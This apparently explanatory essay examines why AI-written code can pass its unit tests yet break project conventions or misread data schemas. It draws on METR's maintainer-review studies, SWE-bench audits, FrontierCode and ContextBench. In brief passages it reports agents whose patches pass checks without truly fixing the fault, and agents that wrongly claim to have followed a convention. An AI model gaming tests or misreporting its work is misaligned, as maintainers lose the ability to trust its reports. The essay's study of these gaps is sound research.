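# Design faults in AI-written code that passes its tests: broken conventions and wrong data schemas

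## What passing tests shows about code and what it leaves open

A coding agent is a language model that works over many steps in a repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history), reading files, editing them and running commands. A user describes a task in ordinary English, often by pasting in a bug report, and the agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Most shared projects review a patch before accepting it. The author submits it as a pull request, and a maintainer reads the changes, asks for corrections, and then merges or rejects the work.

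A machine usually checks the patch before any person does, by running the project's unit tests. A unit test is a small program that calls one piece of the code with a known input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. For example, a test for a function that reverses a word might call it with "abc" and check that it returns "cba".

People who work on the same code also rely on shared rules that no test checks. A convention is a project's own way of doing something, such as which helper function to call for dates or how to word an error message. It may be written down or visible only in the code. A broad example appears in the *FAQ.md* of stdlib, a large JavaScript library for scientific computing, which says "Code should be of one voice". It is hard to see how a test could check that. A schema consists of the names, types, units, keys and allowed values that a piece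 of data has, and code that reads the data has to match it. Because of how tests work, a patch can pass every one and still break a convention or get a schema wrong.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from a family of benchmarks that began with Jimenez and colleagues' *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories. Claude 2, the best model in that first evaluation, solved 1.96% of them.

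Each problem comes from a pull request that maintainers merged, which fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the merge, but not the human fix (the "gold patch") or the tests that came with it (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). It answers with a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, which the grader applies to the old snapshot of the repository (*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, 2025).

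Then the grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code because of the fault and should pass after a fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix. Suppose a date parser crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test would parse that date, and the pass-to-pass tests would parse dates that already worked. The first group gives evidence that the patch repairs the fault, and the second that it preserves old behaviour. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's builders run the fail-to-pass tests before and after the human patch and keep the task only if the results change from fail to pass.

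Under the official grading rule, described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an attempt fails if any test in either group fails, so a nearly complete fix scores the same as no fix. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a patch passes every test.

Both groups cover less than their names might suggest. SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that professional developers vetted, runs only the test files that the human author changed. Brand and Denain point to work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' whole test suites on patches from models and found that some patches had broken things elsewhere.

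The later SWE-Bench Pro grades longer tasks in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require implementation details that the task never mentions. Others check too little and pass incomplete fixes. Low coverage was the problem human reviewers picked most often on 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated pipeline put the figure at 4.1%. These faults matter more now that frontier models' scores on the public tasks have risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

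These are faults in particular tests, and careful people could repair them. Even a perfect repair would leave something open.

### The set of programs that tests accept

Write a test suite T as a list of inputs and expected outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on up to (xₙ, yₙ). A program p passes if p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Call the set of all programs that pass A(T). Any suite that accepts one program accepts a vast number of others, because a programmer can rename variables, copy a helper function instead of calling it, split one function into five or add a branch that never runs, all without changing a single output. **Passing the tests establishes that a patch belongs to A(T). Design quality is a choice among the members of A(T).**

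Adding tests makes A(T) smaller, since each new input rules out the programs that get it wrong. This works well against bugs. But if two programs agree on every possible input, more tests can't rule out one without the other, even though one may be much messier.

"Output" here has to mean anything a test can observe, which includes more than return values. A test can count a function's parameters, time it, or search the source text for a forbidden call. Once a team writes a check like this for a convention, the convention is part of T, and a violation fails just as a bug would. Teams do this for some conventions, but others exist only in what developers know or in the patterns of the surrounding code.

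The choice of tasks also matters. On SWE-bench Verified, annotators judged that 39% of the fixes would take less than 15 minutes, and the human patches in that group change five lines on average. They put another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and those patches average 14 lines. A five-line patch can call the wrong helper, but it can hardly put a whole feature in the wrong layer of an application. Nearly half the tasks also come from one project, the web framework Django, and Brand and Denain think models probably already know the architecture and style of such repositories from training. A high pass rate on small repairs to famous code is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will follow the conventions of a private codebase it has never seen.

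### One function, written twice

A small case from stdlib shows two members of A(T) side by side. The task was to write `sliceGraphemeClusters`, which extracts part of a string. A grapheme cluster is what a reader perceives as one character. JavaScript stores text in smaller units, and an emoji with a skin tone takes up several of them, so a naive cut can split a visible character. The new function had to count in whole clusters. For example, given "hello", 0 and 3, it returns "hel".

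METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave this task to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It published both versions of the code in August 2025, in the appendix to one of its two studies of how human reviewers judge agents' patches. The agent's function passed all 26 of the human author's test cases, which the agent could not see. The cases fell into ten categories and covered empty strings, positions past the end, negative positions that count backwards, Hindi and Chinese text, and a family emoji made of several people. METR's reviewer called the tests very thorough and the two versions functionally identical, but still found things to correct in the agent's tests, documentation, formatting and code quality. The reviewer estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes.

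Both versions need to know how many clusters the string contains. The human author called a function that does exactly this job:

```javascript
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );
```

The project publishes that helper as a package in its own right. For the string "last man standing", the examples for stdlib's *numGraphemeClusters* give the answer 17. The agent worked the number out afresh:

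```javascript
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

Here `findAllBreaks` is a new private function of about 20 lines that goes through the string and records where each cluster ends. The agent's version needs those positions later and has the advantage of getting them in one pass, whereas the human version goes through the string once to count and again to cut. But the project now has a second place that works out how many clusters a string has, and the new code is slightly wrong. It counts one cluster in an empty string, which has none. A check for `count === 0` a few lines later can never succeed, because the count is a length plus one. The function still returns the right answer for an empty string, because any slice of an empty string is empty, so the test for empty strings passes. The wrong count would cause harm only if somebody copied the line into a function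 where the number matters.

The agent also put three type checks at the top, one for each argument, along these lines:

```javascript
if ( !isInteger( start ) ) {
	throw new TypeError( /* message */ );
}
```

With the checks and the private function, its code comes to roughly twice the length of the human version, counting comments and blank lines.

The checks change how the code behaves on inputs that the tests don't cover. When asked for the slice of "hello" from position 1.5 to position 3, the agent's version stops with an error, while the human version returns "l" because 2 is the only whole position in that range. If the third argument is left out, the agent's version also stops with an error, while the human version returns an empty string. The two versions are therefore "functionally identical" only for valid input. Many programmers would prefer the agent's behaviour because callers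 learn of their mistakes at once.

Whether the checks belong here depends on stdlib's convention for "base" packages, because the package's path is `string/base/slice-grapheme-clusters`. Someone who read only stdlib's general guide for contributors, *Packages*, would probably add the checks, because the guide says unit tests should cover argument validation and confirm that a package guards against unintended inputs. The more specific rule is in a GitHub issue that tracks work on this family of functions, *refactor string packages handling grapheme clusters in terms of "base" packages*. In it, project member kgryte (2023) describes a base package as "often similar to the top-level package, but stripped of input argument validation" and of optional arguments. The top-level function, which most users call, validates the arguments and then calls the base function to do the work.

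That division of labour fits the project's stated philosophy. Athan's *Zen of stdlib* lists "Push complexity up the stack" among its principles and calls for simple, predictable lower-level functions. The developer James Garbutt (2025) argues similarly that, for JavaScript packages in general, the project that owns the data should usually validate it, and the libraries it depends on should not each repeat the validation.

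The project's own documents therefore supported the METR reviewer's use of the word "redundant", though kgryte's "often" is weaker than a ban. The task text did not state the rule, but it linked to a related base package, and the agent had internet access and was told to search the repository for context.

### Bugs, broken conventions and wrong assumptions about data

People tend to say of all such code that "the tests missed something", which runs together three different faults.

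**A functional bug that the tests missed** is a wrong output on an input that the code ought to handle. Another of METR's tasks nearly provides an example. The agent had to add support for type aliases, which are second names for existing types, to Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. Users of Hypothesis can register their own generator for a type. The agent's patch used the underlying type and ignored any generator that a user had registered for the alias. Two of the human author's tests happened to cover this case, and the patch failed them. Without those two tests, the patch would have passed with the bug in it, so the way to catch this kind of fault is to add more tests.

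**Working code that breaks a convention** gives the right outputs, so more tests of results on valid input won't distinguish the agent's `count` from a call to `numGraphemeClusters`. Both produce the same slices. To catch the fault, a reader has to know the helper exists, or a linter, a program that scans source text for forbidden patterns, has to include a rule for it. stdlib has automated the mechanical checks it can, but its guide still warns that automation "cannot adequately capture the inevitable exceptions and nuance to many rules". A base function that should skip the usual validation is a fair example.

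**Code that is right only for data of an assumed shape** does its job perfectly on the data its author had in mind. Take an invented shop:

```python
def order_total(order):
    return sum(item["price"] for item in order["items"])
```

The author assumes that prices are in euros and writes a test that expects two items at 12.50 and 7.50 to total 20. The test passes. But the shop's real database stores prices in cents, so the same order arrives as 1250 and 750 and the function returns 2000. Nothing crashes, because 2000 is also a valid number. If the real field were named `unit_price`, Python would raise an error on the first order. Errors like this often expose wrong names but seldom expose wrong units or meanings. Even a wrong name raises no error if the author wrote `item.get("price", 0)`, which returns 0 when the field is missing.

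The addition in `order_total` is correct, so reading the function alone won't reveal the fault. The fault is a mismatch between the code and data that may not be in the repository. A test can expose it, but only if the test's input matches the real data. If whoever wrote the code also writes the fixture (sample data for a test) or the mock (a stand-in for a real component), they can repeat the same mistake there.

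It is not always clear which of these faults a piece of code has. METR also had an agent write a `forEach` function for stdlib, which calls a given function once for each element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterwards, while the human version returned nothing. If an array-like object had a gap in it, the agent's version skipped the gap, while the human version called the function with an undefined value. The issue text didn't specify either behaviour, no test covered them, and METR's reviewer could not say which version was right. If the project documents one behaviour, the other is a bug. If the project doesn't document it but the neighbouring functions all behave differently from the agent's, the agent has broken a convention. If the code's author assumed that nobody would pass in an array with gaps, that is an assumption about data.

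Broken conventions and wrong data assumptions can be called silent deviations when no check catches them and the agent does not report them. They need not be deliberate. An agent typically edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again until the failures stop. It gets a failure message when a test covers a bug, but not when it duplicates a helper or when a price is in the wrong unit and the test data uses the same unit. The test results are then the same as for a faultless patch, and the agent can truthfully tell the maintainer that all tests pass. It cannot report a deviation it is unaware of, such as not using `numGraphemeClusters` because it never came across it.

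The two faults also come to light differently, if at all. The shop's customers will notice an order for 2,000 euros fairly soon, though a subtler error in a monthly report could last for years. The second cluster count in stdlib might never give a user a wrong answer. It causes trouble for the next person who changes how the library counts clusters and updates the helper without knowing about the second count.

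## How often reviewers reject code that passes its tests

Reviewers can reject a pull request for faults that tests don't catch, such as a duplicated helper. One way to measure how much tests miss is to show reviewers patches that passed and count the rejections. METR has done this twice. In August 2025, its own staff reviewed patches from one model, and in March 2026, it paid maintainers to review patches from five models.

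### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

For the August study, METR took 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried them all, and 38% of its runs passed every test that the human author had written. With so few tasks, the margin of error is 19 percentage points either way.

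METR then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of them. The reviewers judged that a maintainer could not merge any of the 15 patches without substantial extra work, though four had passed the tests. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the time a human had taken to complete an average task from scratch. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes. METR describes these estimates as very rough.

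A patch could have several kinds of fault at once. METR reports percentages, but with groups this small the counts are easier to read:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed any | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
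| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Most of this table has little to do with design. One of the four passing patches had a plain bug that the tests missed. Missing tests and documentation are unfinished work, and a linter can find most formatting errors. METR had told the agent to run the project's linters, but this evidently didn't help much. Only the last row, which covers code that is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain, concerns design. The August evidence for design faults in code that passes its tests therefore consists of two patches, one of them the `sliceGraphemeClusters` function.

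Four patches are also too few to show that reviewers reject nearly everything. Reviewers who accept half of all passing patches would still reject four in a row one time in 16, and reviewers who accept a third would do so about one time in five. The reviewers weren't maintainers of these projects, and they had the human version beside them. Nobody put human patches through the same review to see how many would fail. As METR points out, stdlib and Hypothesis also hold contributors to higher standards than many software projects do.

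### The maintainers' verdicts

METR fixed most of these problems in the March 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI, a research institute, with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

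METR also put 47 human-written patches, all of which the projects had originally merged, into the same review queue. The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 32 of the 47, or 68%.

That figure is surprisingly low for code that had already been merged, but the rejected human patches were mostly close to acceptable. Maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and METR thinks the shortfall partly reflects personal judgement about the last details. Standards may also have changed since the original merge.

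Maintainers reject about a third of finished human patches, so they presumably reject some good agent patches for the same reasons. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because the human patches all pass the tests.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected without further review. To check this shortcut, it had maintainers look at 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid fix among them for only one issue.

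On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let g be the average pass rate and m the average share of tasks on which maintainers accepted the patch:

g − m = 34.9

g − m/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23 and g about 58. This means the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and maintainers accepted their work on about 23%. Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the adjustment. METR writes that maintainers would refuse "roughly half" of passing patches even after the adjustment, but these averages put the share nearer four in ten, and about six in ten before adjusting.

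The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human patches. A rough 95% interval for 32 acceptances out of 47 runs from 54% to 80%, and replacing 68% with either end of that range gives gaps of about 15 and 29 points, respectively. Some maintainers may also have recognised patches from their own project's history, which would raise the human baseline and make the adjusted gap too large. Only a much larger error than either of these would eliminate the gap.

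The gap is 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their larger gaps come from a strict reviewer or a strict project.

The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request, because METR had uploaded the patches to old versions of the repositories. Authors would normally fix the style errors these checks flag before anyone read the patch, so some of the rejections may be for faults that would seldom reach a reviewer. But METR also removed some grounds for rejection by deleting leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in the August study.

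### What the maintainers objected to

The 24-point gap covers rejections of every kind, not only those for design faults. Maintainers could choose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the last, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards, directly concerns broken conventions.

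METR's text describes how the mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model but gives no percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the study as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. The main improvement was that patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

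Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score can evidently differ a good deal in how maintainers judge their code.

Even an exact figure for code-quality rejections would leave out some design faults. Each rejection has one main reason, so a patch with both a bug and a broken convention would probably count as a bug. The category also includes untidy style that a formatter could fix.

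Newer models still write code that passes checks but doesn't work correctly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real security bugs. They checked whether the input that had crashed the program still did, then ran the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. In one PHP bug, for example, a patch could stop the crash by raising an error on any unusual input, including input that PHP should accept, and still pass the existing tests.

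### One attempt and no revision

METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the 47 human patches were the final versions that projects merged. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems.

Raida and Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent pull requests on GitHub from May to July 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In 78.9% of them, a single developer handled both the review and any corrections. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that had one reviewer. A patch that a maintainer in METR's study would send back may therefore need only a few edits from someone who knows the code, which fits the 26 minutes estimated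 in August.

Merge rates are a poor measure of code quality because they depend heavily on who does the merging. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones in five repositories during the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans', but most of that gap seems to come from people merging their own work. Somebody other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans'.

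*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed and raises the same problem, that merge outcomes depend on how a project works as well as on what the agent can do. Rejections are also hard to interpret. Among 306 rejected agent fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3% had become inactive and another 5.9% were rejected in favour of a different pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports Hindi and colleagues' finding that projects closed most rejected agent pull requests without any inline review comments.

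METR's setup is artificial, but a maintainer read every passing patch and recorded a decision on it. These decisions are more useful for finding out what tests miss than a much larger number of unexplained merges.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 5.5), so the gap seemed to be widening. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. The trend runs the other way in scikit-learn. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art on release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

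METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. GPT-5's was 39 minutes by the tests and 2 minutes by maintainers. These numbers are imprecise because the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths, and METR draws no conclusion from them about the rate of improvement.

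The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* fits different lines to METR's acceptance rates and tests how well each predicts a point left out of the fit. A flat line did best, with a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line. The post concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year.

With only five models, a modest improvement would be almost impossible to detect, and GPT-5, which comes late in the series, flattens the trend line because its code quality is weaker. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, thinks even a tenfold shortfall will soon close because capabilities double every three to six months. That may be true of task length, but it is less clear that models are getting better at following a project's conventions at the same speed.

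The blog post makes one good point, which is that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies of later models described below have different designs, so they can show that the problem persists but not whether the 24-point gap has narrowed or widened. Repeating METR's study on the same tasks would also be problematic now. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

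FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, comes closest to a maintainer's review of code by 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and set the conditions for merging a solution. Tests and language models, rather than maintainers, check each patch against those conditions. A patch that violates any "blocker" condition scores zero.

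In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, so the score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The sets are nested, so the easiest 50 tasks must average about 87% if the same settings produced all three figures. The scores don't separate bugs from quality problems, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, so the June scores shouldn't be compared with later ones.

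One FrontierCode task gives a clear example of a fault that running the program won't reveal. The agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The maintainer wanted both lines to go through the new function:

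```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the program's standard error stream, and `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes there too, so both versions print the same text. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will split each warning between the file and the screen. The maintainer had said this must be fixed before the code could be merged. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which turns reviewers' requests into separate tests, also found many repairs that passed the functional tests but broke a reviewer's constraint.

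The most recent study, *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), uses much larger tasks. Its 43 tasks come from internal company records of work on mature codebases. (Several of the researchers work at Alibaba.) Each task begins with a product requirement document, which sets out the business rules and technical constraints for a change. The accepted changes have a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files, while the human patches in METR's March sample average about 17 lines.

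Experts approved a list of 750 weighted requirements for these tasks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated each requirement as fully met (1), partly met (0.5) or missed (0), and a patch's score is the weighted average of its ratings times 100. For example, a patch that fully meets a requirement of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and misses one of weight 1 scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or about 67. A patch counts as a complete delivery if it scores at least 95 and misses no requirement. Human annotators rechecked all 750 verdicts on one model's patches and agreed with 95.2% of them.

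The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed six of the 43 tasks (14.0%). The changes that the company had accepted scored 98.35 on average, so the standard is achievable. But those changes came from conversations where a developer could clarify the request and correct the agent, while the models in the test worked from a single final document. METR's study had the same single-attempt problem, which probably matters more on these tasks.

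The 86% that GPT-5.6-Sol did not complete doesn't measure the same thing as METR's gap. The main scores are based on the list of requirements, not a test suite, so there is no pass rate to subtract from. Most of the lost credit was also for functional faults. Across the eight main models, 72.0% of it came from incomplete features or from parts the agent never connected to the rest of the system, such as a handler it wrote but didn't register.

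Liu and colleagues scored conventions separately, and those scores don't affect the results above. The convention scores run from 48.9 to 59.5 out of 100, while naming scores are all around 90 or higher. Even an accepted patch might score below 100 on conventions, so a score of 58 is hard to interpret alone. The differences between models are more informative. With the same agent software, GPT-5.6-Sol beat MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the eight main models, by 26 points on meeting the requirements (78.1 against 52.1) but by only 7 on following conventions (58.2 against 51.1).

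## How agents depart from a codebase's conventions without saying so

A low score for following conventions doesn't tell us what went wrong. The agent may never have opened the file that states the rule, or it may have read the rule and taken it to apply to some other part of the code. To follow a convention, an agent has to find it, work out where it applies, recognise that the code it is writing is one of those places, and then write it that way even if it would normally write something else. If it departs from the convention, it should tell the maintainer. Researchers know much more about some of these steps than about others:

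| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the convention | The agent never opens the document or code that shows it | Good for code that a fix depends on, thin for conventions |
| Working out its scope | The agent applies the rule too widely or too narrowly | Controlled experiments |
| Recognising that it applies | The agent has seen the rule but doesn't connect it with the new code | A few individual cases |
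| Following it against habit | The agent writes what was common in its training data | Experiments show that the habits exist; how often they win in real projects is conjecture |
| Reporting a departure | The agent says nothing, or wrongly claims to have complied | Experiments and session logs, which miss departures that nobody noticed |

### A missing changelog entry and a missing recovery

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe two patches that each passed all the functional checks for their task and still broke a rule of the project. (The paper's main subject is RepoNorm, a method for collecting such rules automatically. These two agents worked without it.)

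The first patch was for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. The task was to add an option to ignore case in its `groupby` filter, which sorts items into groups. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote the option for both the ordinary and the asynchronous version of the filter. It added tests to two files and updated the function's documentation, including a note about the version in which the behaviour changed. The patch passed all 171 checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires an entry in the changelog, `CHANGES.rst`, and the patch didn't add one. The task description didn't mention the changelog.

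The agent did write the version note, which the same guide requires. It may have read the guide and missed one item, or it may have copied the note's style from neighbouring functions without opening the guide. We can't tell which from the patch alone.

The second patch was for Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models process. A Python function passes the text to a fast encoder written in Rust, and the Rust encoder rejects some malformed text. The usual culprits are surrogates. The UTF-16 text format writes most emoji as a pair of special codes called surrogates, which mean nothing on their own, but a Python string can end up containing them if an earlier program decoded some text badly. Tiktoken recovers from this, in simplified form, as follows:

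```python
try:
    return rust_encode(text)
except UnicodeEncodeError:
    text = text.encode("utf-16", "surrogatepass").decode("utf-16", "replace")
    return rust_encode(text)
```

The fourth line joins paired halves into a proper character and replaces any unpaired half with the standard symbol for an unknown character. A comment in the source explains why the recovery is there.

DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option for encoding text in overlapping windows of characters. The task told it to keep the recovery for ordinary calls, and it did. The new branch, however, called the Rust encoder directly:

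```python
for chunk in windows(text, chunk_size, chunk_overlap):
    tokens = rust_encode(chunk)
```

In simplified terms, a string with a damaged emoji encodes normally without the new option but stops the program with an error when the option is on. The patch passed all 18 functional checks and failed only a separate check that He and colleagues wrote for the recovery.

The Tiktoken omission is the more serious of the two, because a user encoding a large collection of web text could lose a long job to one bad string. A reviewer is also less likely to spot it, because the old recovery is still in the file and the new lines look fine. The reviewer has to know why the recovery exists and notice that the new branch can receive the same bad text. Jinja's new option works for everyone who uses it, and a maintainer can add the missing changelog line in a minute. A script could find that omission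 by checking whether a patch that changes the code also changes `CHANGES.rst`.

The code has to do the recovery before it splits the text into windows. Copying the `try` and `except` into the loop would stop the crash, but a window can end between the two halves of an emoji. Each half would then be a stray surrogate, and the user would get two unknown-character symbols instead of one emoji.

The Tiktoken fault is arguably an ordinary bug that the tests missed, since a test with a stray surrogate would expose it. It is also a broken convention, because the main clue that such text matters is how the existing code treats it.

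Omissions like Jinja's seem to be much more common. He et al. ran three models on 121 tasks without added guidance. On the average task, the models met 25% to 34% of the applicable rules about tests, documentation, changelogs, style and typing, but 88% to 96% of those about how the code behaves and what it exposes to other code. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all from their makers' cheaper lines, so stronger models may do better.

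### Finding the convention

The most detailed measurements of what agents look at come from *ContextBench* (2026), which has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. It favours the harder tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, developers started from the human patch and traced the functions, classes and data that the changed lines depended on. They called the result the gold context, a set of code that is enough to solve the task and as small as the developers could make it.

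To check a gold context, they had GPT-5 attempt the task several times with only that context. If at least one attempt passed the official tests, a second developer removed whatever seemed unnecessary. If none did, two more developers annotated the task in turn, and all three then agreed on a final version.

The benchmark's software records every piece of code that an agent opens. Before submitting its patch, the agent must also list the code it considers essential. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent's selection covers, and precision is the share of the agent's selection that belongs to the gold context. Suppose the gold context has 100 lines and the agent settles on 200, of which 60 are in the gold context. Its recall is 60% and its precision 30%, which is almost exactly how GPT-5 scored. These are the results for four models on a 500-task subset, all with the same simple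 agent software:

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

So even the best of these 2025 models missed more than a quarter of the relevant files. More elaborate search software didn't help much. With GPT-5, four specialised agents found between 61% and 73% of the relevant files, while the simple agent, which searches with ordinary shell commands, found 68% with far better precision.

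Agents also opened relevant code and then failed to use it. *ContextBench* calls this loss the "usage drop", where 0 means no loss. It was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 0.43 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. The measure seems to rest on the agent's own list of essential code, which may not match what influenced the patch. Still, it suggests that showing an agent the relevant code is not enough to ensure the agent uses it.

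This evidence about conventions is indirect, because an agent could have perfect recall on *ContextBench* without learning that a project keeps a changelog. The gold context would include a helper function that the human patch called, such as `numGraphemeClusters` in stdlib. It would probably not include Jinja's contribution guide, because no line of the new filter depends on the guide and GPT-5 could pass the tests without it.

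Other results suggest that agents often don't look in the right place. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, which has 427 samples from 25 repositories, logged agent runs missed every relevant file in 27% to 35% of samples. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) found that agents searched for a project's written policies in only 28.9% of runs even when the prompt told them to.

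### Working out where it applies

He and colleagues describe a convention by four things: what to do, which files it covers, the condition that triggers it, and any exception. A changelog rule is easy to describe this way because most of it is written in the guide, but a convention that exists only in code can be much harder to describe.

In Jinja, for example, the filters that select one element from a list (`first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`) return a special "undefined" value, which users can configure, when the list is empty. Filters that combine elements don't follow this convention. For an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. An agent that read only the first five filters might conclude that every filter that turns a list into a single value should return "undefined" for an empty list. An agent adding a median filter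 would need to decide which kind it was, since a median is sometimes an element of the list and sometimes the average of two elements.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents judge a convention's scope when files disagree. They built a small web application with six endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests), three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add one more endpoint for tasks. They tested six choices, such as whether an identifier is a number (`"id": 1`) or a string (`"id": "1"`), varying how the existing files handled one choice at a time. The hidden tests accepted either version. They ran each agent 15 times on every arrangement, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The prompt told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions.

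When all three task files used one version and all three project files used the other, the agents nearly always followed the task files. They used the alternative version in 347 of 360 runs (96%) when it appeared in the task files, but in only 13 of 360 (4%) when it appeared in the project files. In the 45 identifier trials where Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a conflicting project file, it always had the project files in view and discussed the mismatch in 22 of the trials, so the agents had not simply overlooked those files.

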